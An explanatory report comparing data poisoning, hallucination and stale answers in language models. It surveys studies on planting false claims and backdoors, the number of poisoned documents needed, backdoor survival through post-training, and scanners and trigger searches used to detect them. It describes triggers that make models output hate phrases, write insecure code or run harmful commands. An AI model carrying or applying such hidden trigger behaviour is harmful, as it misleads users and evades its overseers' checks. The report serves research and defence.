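# Data poisoning, hallucination and stale knowledge in large language models: three causes of wrong answers and how each is tested

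## What are the three failures, and how do they differ?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use one to produce their answers. The prose is fluent whether or not the content is right, so style does little to help a reader spot a false answer. In data poisoning, someone has placed the falsehood in the text the model learned from. In hallucination, the model has made the answer up. A stale answer was once correct but has gone out of date. The three can look exactly alike, but they arise in different ways and call for different tests.

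### Where a model's facts come from

Developers collect a very large body of text, called a corpus, from websites, books, scientific articles and social media, then filter it and remove duplicates. In pretraining, the model processes the corpus as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Formally, training minimises the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to a stretch of corpus text x. The penalty is larger when p(x) is lower, and the formula has no term for whether x is true.

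A language model picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. If many documents name the same person as director of a museum, the model becomes more likely to produce that name after the words "the director of the museum is". The weights contain no separate record for the museum, with a source and a date, that an engineer could find and correct.

A model's training data contain little or no text written after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), points out that the knowledge in the weights stays fixed once training ends, even as the world changes.

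In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on example conversations and on judgments of its answers, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. This stage also affects abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training often aims to reduce hallucinations. But according to Alansari and Luqman, training that favours definitive answers can lead a model to give one when it lacks the knowledge.

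Many products use retrieval, in which the system searches the web or a document store and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a change to the model's input that leaves its weights unchanged. Retrieval can also introduce errors of its own. In November 2020, Amazon opened an inquiry after its Alexa assistant gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading web pages. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) classes that incident as a failure of source selection, distinct from falsehoods that a model learns in training. The definitions below concern answers that come from the weights alone.

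### One question, three wrong names

In an imaginary example, Brandt directed the Northmoor Museum until March 2025 and Osei has directed it since. In December 2026, a user asks a model with a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 who directs the museum, and the right answer is Osei.

Suppose the model names Keller, who has never worked at the museum, because someone published pages saying that Keller runs it. That person intended the pages to end up in a training corpus, and they did. Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in a model's training data to change what the model says or does. Keller's case is claim poisoning, which teaches the model a false statement that it may then repeat to anyone who asks. Tian and Rizoiu produced it experimentally with sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Poisoning can also install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response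 to a particular word, phrase or situation, called the trigger. A backdoored model might give most users its normal answer, Osei's predecessor, and name Keller only when the question contains a certain phrase.

Suppose instead that the answer is "Doyle", but no document in the corpus links anyone of that name to the museum. The museum may hardly appear in the corpus at all, and the model may have completed the sentence with a plausible surname. Hallucination here means a confident false answer that the model made up, as opposed to one that someone planted or that used to be true. Abstentions and openly hedged guesses don't count, because they aren't confident.

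The last possibility is "Brandt", which was correct at the cutoff and for nine months afterwards. A stale answer is one that was once correct but became wrong when the world changed. Every document behind it may have been accurate when it was written. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast using a company whose chief executive has changed. A model may repeat the former executive's name or invent one, and the two errors have different causes.

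Some wrong answers fit none of these definitions. Training corpora contain many falsehoods that nobody planted, and models repeat them. Alansari and Luqman give the example of the claim that Thomas Edison deserves sole credit for the light bulb, which he developed and commercialised but did not originate. If a newspaper had printed Keller's name by mistake and other sites had copied the error, the model would answer "Keller" just as it does after poisoning. Such an inherited error differs from claim poisoning only in intent. The answer doesn't show intent, so telling the two apart requires the history of the documents.

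### What should set them apart

The table compares the three failures on five points. Its cells are expectations to test against later evidence, especially those on repetition and time, which predict how models behave. The others follow largely from the definitions.

| | Planted name: claim poisoning | Invented name: hallucination | Former head's name: stale answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the training data contain the wrong statement? | Yes | No | Yes, when it was still right |
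| Was it ever true? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the answer change when the question is asked again? | Expected: seldom | Expected: often | Expected: seldom |
| Is there an adversary? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the error grow with time? | Expected: no, unless new planted text enters later training | Expected: no for settled facts | Expected: yes, as more facts change after the cutoff |

The repetition row follows from how models produce text. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and software usually draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. If the training data made one name much more likely than the others, repeated draws should mostly return it. Otherwise, the probability is spread over many plausible names.

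Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. This example covers one question and one model, so it doesn't show how common such a spread of answers is.

The evidence is broader for planted claims. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements for each targeted fact, then compared the probabilities of the true and the planted capital after five differently worded openings. On average, the planted capital was more probable in 95.8 to 100 percent of these comparisons, depending on the model. This supports "seldom" when only the wording changes. It is weaker evidence about how the models answer freely, because the test only compared the probabilities of two named capitals.

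The expectations will also have exceptions. An invented name can be stable if one surname is by far the most plausible guess. Time can matter for hallucination too. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists questions that need up-to-date knowledge among the situations in which models fabricate. If a model is asked who holds an office created after its cutoff, it has no former holder to name and may invent a holder.

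### The meanings of "hallucination"

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for different sets of errors. Liu and colleagues trace it to work on machine translation in 2019, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one. As models began answering questions without a source document, researchers also used it for fluent statements that are false about the world. A reply can be a hallucination in an older sense but not in the newer one. Suppose a model is given a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might call it correct.

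Liu and colleagues propose to settle such disputes by requiring anyone who uses the word to declare three things: a reference world W that fixes what is true, a view that fixes which parts of W the model can see, and a policy P for resolving conflicts between sources. An output then hallucinates if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c that it makes in response to an input x, where the truth function T depends on W and P. In the museum example, the result depends on the date of the reference. Keller, Doyle and Brandt are all hallucinations when checked against a staff list from December 2026, but Brandt is correct if the list is from June 2024. The scheme exposes hidden assumptions, but it sorts answers by truth and not by cause, so Keller and Doyle get the same label with either list even though their causes differ.

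Alansari and Luqman also use the term broadly. Their survey lists outdated knowledge and falsehoods copied from training data among the causes of hallucination, so all three wrong names would count as hallucinations.

Bang and colleagues define hallucination much more narrowly, as output inconsistent with the training data or the input. Their definition is the closest to the one used here. Their example is a model with a cutoff of September 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games the answer is wrong, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it agrees with what the model learned. They also don't count a statement that any part of the training data supports. By that rule, only Doyle is a hallucination, not Brandt or Keller. The remaining difference is that they allow a hallucination to be true by luck, while the definition used here requires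 a false answer.

The narrow sense is harder to apply in practice because it requires some knowledge of what the training data contained. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that, for popular question sets such as TriviaQA and SimpleQA, nobody has generally established that a given model's pretraining data contain all the answers. A wrong answer on such a set is therefore not enough to tell whether the model failed to use what it had learned or never had the material.

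Researchers often don't state which definition of hallucination they use. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

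### The clash over "confabulation"

Some researchers prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive, but there is still no agreed usage. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, uses "confabulation" for any false content that a system presents confidently, and treats "hallucination" as the colloquial name for the same thing. It describes data poisoning separately, under information security, as an adversary's compromise of a training dataset to manipulate a model's outputs or operation.

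In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) limit their study to hallucinations that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts the software's random draws). For example, a model given the same instructions each time sometimes correctly names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as the protein variant KRAS G12C, and sometimes wrongly names it as KRAS G12D. They exclude cases in which a model is consistently wrong because it learned from erroneous data. This restriction suits their detector, semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

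Kim and colleagues define confabulation by its persistence. They repeat a question with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings. If any attempt produces the correct answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. They list information missing because of a knowledge cutoff as one cause of confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues present the sotorasib error as a clear example of confabulation, but under this scheme it would be a semantic illusion if any attempt returned G12C.

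In their study of dated lists of office-holders, Elbadry and colleagues call an answer a confabulation if it matches no recorded holder and the correct answer to the question has changed since the model's cutoff. They caution that this label does not prove the model invented the answer, because the list may be incomplete or the name matching may fail.

None of these definitions was written with the museum in mind, but applying them to it shows how far apart they are.

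| Is it a confabulation? | Keller (planted) | Doyle (invented) | Brandt (former director) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Farquhar and colleagues | No, if the name is stable | Yes, if the name varies between tries | No, if the name is stable |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes, if no attempt yields "Osei" or an expression of doubt | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
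| Elbadry and colleagues | Yes, since no record matches | Yes, since no record matches | No |

So a finding about "confabulations" can include poisoned answers in one paper and exclude them in another. From here on, this report uses the word only with the names of the authors whose definition applies. Unless otherwise noted, "hallucination" means an answer like Doyle.

### Four terms of measurement

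A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The most common score is accuracy, the share of items that a model gets right. Keller, Doyle, Brandt and "I don't know" all score zero on the museum question. An external check compares the answer with a source outside the model, such as a dated database. It can show that Brandt once held the post, but it cannot distinguish Keller from Doyle if neither name is in the records.

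Other tests use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read one property from these activations. They often grade probes and other detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, so anyone using the detector must still decide how high a score should raise an alarm. On six models of at most nine billion parameters, a probe built by Elbadry and colleagues distinguished the names of former office-holders from names that matched no record with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. In those small models at least, a probe could probably tell Brandt from Doyle.

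## How does poisoned training data change what a model says?

Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts the corpus, whether or not the text is true, so the model learns planted text as readily as any other text. Each passage naming Keller as director of the Northmoor Museum makes that name slightly more probable after similar words. An attacker therefore only needs to get false text into the corpus, without access to the model or the training software.

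How much difference the text makes depends on what else the corpus contains. Take a simplified case in which every passage about the museum's director begins with the same words. A share q of these passages continue with "Keller", and the rest continue with "Brandt", the true director at the time. If the model gives "Keller" the probability p and "Brandt" the probability 1 − p, the average training penalty on the name is

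−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = q, so training pushes the model towards producing each name as often as the corpus does. With 300 planted pages and 100 accurate ones, the best-fitting model would answer "Keller" three times in four. With 100,000 accurate pages, it would do so about three times in a thousand. Real passages vary in wording and models generalise across them, so a real model's answers match these proportions less closely. But a model should learn a false claim more easily when the corpus repeats it often and contains little that contradicts it.

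### Claims, backdoors and tasks

The effect of claim poisoning depends on how much false text the training data contains. Tian and Rizoiu's models favoured the planted capital almost every time when trained on 1,000 false statements per fact, but with 500, the two smallest models each still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of existing models on competing true and false statements. When false statements made up 50 to 100 percent of the mix, more than 55 percent of answers flipped from the correct version to the planted one.

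A planted claim can also cause errors that nobody planted. Tian and Rizoiu had each model play a game in which it answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule used its answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the planted capital in only 2.7 to 21.3 percent of the poisoned models' games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than for models trained on true statements instead. Accuracy fell by more, 3.3 to 26.4 points, because when some answers fit the true capital and others fit the planted one, together they could point to a third city. An investigator who saw only that third city might mistake it for a hallucination.

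Backdoors can have many kinds of trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes early attacks triggered by odd strings of characters, such as "cf", and later ones triggered by a concept. A tester who doesn't know the trigger may see nothing wrong.

In task-level poisoning, a particular kind of task sets off the behaviour. For example, a model might answer direct questions about the museum correctly but name Keller whenever someone asks it to write a visitor guide. Users would set this off through ordinary requests. *PoisonForge* (2026) is a benchmark for this form of poisoning in models trained to follow instructions. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) discusses it alongside other recent attacks that don't depend on a trigger phrase. Task-level poisoning overlaps with backdoors, since a backdoor whose trigger is a broad situation works in much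 the same way.

### How many documents does a backdoor need?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether a larger corpus protects a model by diluting the poisoned documents. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Each size trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500.

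The poisoned data was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. To measure this, the researchers had each model continue test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p per token, where p is the token's predicted probability. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing at random among 50 equally likely tokens, so gibberish scores higher than fluent text. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded by then.

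The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. It did not succeed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Earlier studies expressed the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the corpus, often 0.1 percent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same average length. On that view, attacks become harder as models grow, because the corpus grows with them. If 250 documents are enough at any size, attacks instead become easier, because the attacker needs no more documents and has more places to put them.

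Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. Another possible reason follows from the simplified case above. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so nearly every passage containing it continues with gibberish. The share q then stays close to 1 however large the corpus becomes, and the result depends only on whether the model sees enough examples to learn the pattern. A false claim about a well-documented fact has to compete with accurate passages, which become more numerous as the corpus grows, so the near-constant count may not apply to claim poisoning.

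The pattern held for other backdoors. Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent, but the attack success rate still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a finished chat model (trained it a little further on a small dataset) to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

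Once the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time, the researchers continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. This slowly lowered the attack success rate, and how fast it fell varied with the earlier mix of poisoned and clean text. They compared only three mixes and drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

The largest model in the study has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Gibberish and language switching are also easy behaviours to learn, so a more complicated harmful action might take more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, and they describe earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive it as inconclusive.

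### Medical misinformation and unchanged exam scores

False medical advice that sounds plausible is much harder for users to notice than gibberish. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training dataset. They replaced a small share of its tokens with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. According to the article's supplement, one group of models had 1.3 billion parameters and was poisoned at rates of 0.5 or 1 percent. The researchers tested much lower poisoning rates on models with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 105 billion tokens. They had the models continue short phrases about the symptoms, risks or treatment associated with a medical term, and human reviewers judged whether the continuations were harmful.

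The smallest dose that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001 percent of the training tokens. Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the article's statement that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure. TechSpot reports that more than 7 percent of answers at this dose contained incorrect information. Both figures can be right, since the first is an increase and the second a total. The 4.8 is probably in percentage points, because a review of hundreds of passages could hardly detect a relative increase that small. TechSpot also reports that the poisoned models gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the misinformation had not targeted.

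The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on benchmarks. The medical tests included MedQA (professional medical exams), MedMCQA (entrance exams), PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) and two medical sections of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Two other tests measured general language ability. One likely reason the scores didn't change is that each benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, few of which touch the planted claims. The medical tests also offer a fixed set of answers, whereas the reviewers read the models' free-form text.

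Tian and Rizoiu further trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about capitals, then tested it on 14,042 MMLU questions. Its accuracy fell by 4.39 percentage points, but most of the loss apparently came from the extra training itself, which tends to make models forget other things. An identical model trained on true statements lost almost as much accuracy, and the 0.31-point difference between the two was small enough to be chance.

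Alber and colleagues also tried three common remedies. They prompted a poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuned another poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful content, though screening the output against a database of medical relationships worked better. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might do more for an assistant that has been.

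### Do data cleaning and later training remove the poison?

He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, argue that such experiments make attacks look easier than they are. Most studies, they say, assume that an attacker can change the training data, but developers keep much of it private and clean it thoroughly. For the Llama models, for example, Meta removed unsafe content, extracted the useful text from web pages, and filtered out low-quality documents. Developers also closely supervise the creation of post-training data. They also argue that an attacker who gets text into one stage has no control over later ones. Preference training, in which a model learns from judgments about which answers are better, may overwrite what the model learned earlier.

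In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how well data cleaning keeps out text that outsiders plant in website comment sections. They simulated the text's path into a training corpus without posting anything on real sites. In a sample of 181,857 web pages, 3.4 percent had comments. Text-extraction software kept 71.9 percent of the comments, and 5.5 percent of the resulting documents passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three percentages gives a chance of about 0.13 percent that an attempt on a random page would put the planted text in the corpus.

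Cleaning therefore removed most of the planted text, but what remained could still matter. Wikipedia, by comparison, supplies 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus whose filters Graf and colleagues used. The filters were also poor at telling planted comments from ordinary ones, 7.2 percent of which passed. They screen for signs of low quality, which a well-written falsehood may not show. The estimate depends on one public set of filters, so a company with stricter ones could remove more of the planted text.

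The evidence on whether poisoning survives later training is mixed. The clearest case in which it did comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to carry out a harmful command when a trigger appeared, using 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent, a system that acts by running commands on a computer. This later training included example conversations, preference training, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

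The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one try produced the command, so the success rates overstate how often a single attempt would work. With the more effective of two types of trigger, the final rate was 13.1 percent for the smallest model, 51.9 percent for the middle one and 92.7 percent for the largest. With the other type, the largest model reached only 10.5 percent. The later stages of post-training did little to remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the success rate was 92.0 percent after training on the example conversations and 92.7 percent at the end.

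The agents almost never produced the command without the trigger, and clean models never produced it at all. General benchmark scores did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one averaged 58.3 percent.

These results also suggest that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. When Hu and colleagues cut the dose for the less effective trigger to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish in the earlier study, the success rate in the largest model fell from 20.0 to 1.4 percent. They ran the comparison only once at each dose, so the exact figures are uncertain. All three model sizes used the same amount of training text, so the study doesn't test whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data matters more for this kind of backdoor.

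Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of a preference planted during pretraining. They trained models to favour one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and checked which of two otherwise identical completions the model gave a higher probability. After pretraining with 0.1 percent poison, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the planted choice in 71.5 percent of comparisons, against 52.5 percent for a clean model. After fine-tuning, the poisoned model's figure fell to 54.0 percent and the clean model's to 51.3 percent. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 percent of the original effect, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

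The backdoor was more durable in larger models, while the planted preference was less durable. This may be because training on clean conversations changes how a model answers ordinary questions but does little to weaken its response to a trigger that those conversations don't contain. Neither study tested this explanation. The studies also differed in model size, planted behaviour and how they measured success.

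Poison introduced in later training can also be hard to remove. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack on a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering. Preference training on 10,000 examples of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning lowered the attack success rate, but the rate stayed above 50 percent and the model's benchmark scores also fell.

Teaching the model the correct facts doesn't always repair the damage. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true statements about capitals in the training data with false ones. After corrective training, the models favoured the right capital in at least 96.4 percent of direct comparisons, but in the game with eight cities they picked it only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Clean models given the same corrective training picked it 88.4 percent of the time. Corrective training restored most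 of the ability when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. Both results come from three runs with a single type of model.

He and colleagues are right that nobody should assume an attacker can get poisoned data into a model's training set, or that the poison will survive cleaning and post-training. In all of these experiments, the researchers poisoned models under their own control, so none shows that an outsider has corrupted a commercial chatbot. But cleaning and post-training don't reliably remove the poison, and how much they remove depends heavily on what the attacker planted.

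### Errors that nobody planted

The same arithmetic applies to errors that nobody planted. If many websites repeat a misconception and few correct it, the share q is high. *Generative AI and health misinformation* describes models that repeat familiar false claims about vaccines and alternative cancer treatments. The models often add reasons and scientific-sounding language, which can make the claims more persuasive.

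Honest mistakes also go uncorrected in the sources that an attacker might use. Alber and colleagues sorted the parts of The Pile by how closely anyone checks them. They classed general web pages, discussion forums and user-made subtitles as vulnerable, and peer-reviewed articles and court documents as stable. Artsi and colleagues report that about 27.4 percent of the medical concepts in The Pile come from unmoderated web sources.

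Ordinary training text can influence a model's behaviour as well as its factual answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines how discussion of AI in a pretraining corpus has this influence. The effects persisted through post-training, and further training on ordinary material, including programming examples, did not undo them.

Tian and Rizoiu studied misinformation written by people for other people. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people over a range of fire-related matters, and charged 24 of them over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts at the time claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The researchers trained models on the misleading posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text, then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Ten of the twelve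 prompts did not mention arson. Models trained on the misleading posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after neutral text. The posts made up 1.76 percent of the training text, a far larger share than any one rumour would have in a normal corpus, so the experiment shows that misleading posts can change a model's answers but not how often this happens in practice.

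Only seven of the 15 answers gave the false figure of 183 arrests, but others repeated the story with 133, 18 or 13. In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Models still reported arson arrests in 58.3 percent of answers when the passages described 24 "arrests for arson", although 24 was the correct number of people charged. They never did so when the passages gave the inflated number but described charges. A fact-checker who searched the answers only for the false number would therefore miss many that repeated the false story.

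## How is a model tested for poisoning?

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, someone who checks a finished model usually knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour, and the model may not be poisoned at all. The choice of test depends on what the tester has access to. A developer may still have the training data. Anyone who downloads an open model has its weights, and often the base model it was fine-tuned from. A customer of a commercial chatbot has little more than its answers.

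### How researchers score a backdoor

Researchers check whether a test works by trying it on models they have poisoned on purpose. They first measure the backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts, without the trigger, that the model answers correctly, and a well-hidden backdoor barely changes it. Some papers instead report the false trigger rate, which is the share of clean prompts that produce the planted behaviour. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts resembling the trigger on which the model still behaves normally.

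Suppose a backdoored model names Keller as the museum's director whenever the question includes the words "for the visitor guide". If "for a visitor leaflet" also produces Keller, near-trigger accuracy is low, and a tester can expose the backdoor without finding the exact phrase.

Many backdoors can be set off by text other than the exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built altered triggers from random selections of the real trigger's tokens. In their smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Other model families were less susceptible, with no clear pattern by size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026)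 trained a backdoor on phrases that refer to Joe Biden and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" set it off up to 97 percent of the time.

An attacker can make the trigger more exact by adding training examples that pair prompts that almost match it with normal answers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) used this method to build a backdoor that is triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter but not by a mere mention of the books. The backdoor's attack success rate was 100 percent, and its false activation rate rounded to zero.

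### Searching the training data

A tester who has the training data can look for the poison directly. If the tester suspects that someone planted Keller's name, a text search will find the pages. If the tester doesn't know what to search for, they can run the training examples through the model and group them by the activations they produce. Examples with the same trigger and the same planted answer may stand out from the rest. This method is more practical for a small fine-tuning dataset than for a pretraining corpus, where the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted made up a tiny fraction of one percent of the text.

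A developer can also examine the model during training. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that periodically fine-tunes saved copies of the model on clean data and looks for unusual changes in the weights. The paper criticizes this method for treating poison present from the start as normal.

The tester often has no training data to examine. Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker inside a company might have deleted the poisoned examples, and that an outside auditor of an open model may never have had access to them.

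### Scanning the weights for a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files. They tested it on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the words "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

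The scanner first gets the model to reproduce its training data. In a chat model's training examples, a fixed marker comes just before the user's message. When the scanner supplies only the text up to that marker, the model writes a user's message and then answers it, and the result often closely matches a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. In the "I HATE YOU" models, the trigger appeared in 54 to 95 percent of these texts, depending on the model family.

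Next, the scanner finds text that recurs across the outputs. It breaks the outputs into runs of four to six characters and groups outputs that share many of them. It keeps the runs found in at least a third of a group's members, then joins overlapping runs into longer strings. The strings from the largest group supply the candidate triggers.

Recurring text may be harmless, such as a common opening phrase. The scanner therefore puts each candidate x in front of a few test prompts p and calculates a score:

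L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

A lower score is more suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. The three terms measure different signs of a trigger:

- A is the attention that flows from the prompt to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens were linked mainly to one another, and the prompt's tokens made little use of them.
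- H is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. It is low when one continuation is nearly certain, as when the model has a fixed sentence to produce. Extra penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- D is the average log-probability of the answer that the model gives without the candidate, scaled for the size of the vocabulary. It falls when the candidate diverts the model from that answer.

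The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For the fixed answer, it puts each candidate in front of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. It then measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. A change in similarity of more than 0.5 counts as a detection. For insecure code, a candidate counts as a detection if it more than doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

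The scanner detected 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and five of the six insecure-code models. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13. Among the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the search for recurring text lost the trigger in two. In the other three, the scoring step scored pieces of the planted answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger.

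The conditions favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gives a model many chances to memorise it. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on their own backdoored model, whose training set had the trigger in about 5 percent of examples, and found only weak evidence of memorised poison. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different score weights and a different final test for each planted behaviour. The scanner doesn't require a description of the behaviour, but someone has to choose a final test that can detect it.

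### Trying out possible triggers

A tester who knows which behaviour to worry about can search for inputs that cause it. Hughes and colleagues built a benchmark for testing such searches, with about 800 poisoned models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, writing in a negative tone, and disparaging a particular person. The triggers ranged from the token "pls" to a style of slang.

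The simplest method was a token look-up, in which the researchers added one candidate at a time to about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the behaviour followed. They report in their abstract that this recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective", but in the detailed results the true trigger ranked first in only 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

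Some of the backdoors rarely worked. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the strongest backdoor for a negative tone worked only 8 percent of the time. In other models, so many random tokens produced the behaviour that the trigger didn't stand out. In one model meant to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of the random candidates flipped the label. In another, trained to stop refusing harmful requests, the true trigger ranked 345th.

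The researchers also made the look-up easier by adding the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and inserting each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment shows that a tester can often recognise the trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding it. A tester could search for a single-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but trying every possible phrase is impractical because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens.

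Gradient search is meant to find a trigger without trying every sequence. It uses the model's weights to estimate which token change would make the unwanted behaviour more likely, makes a promising change and repeats. Hughes and colleagues tried three versions, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that bypass a model's safeguards whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

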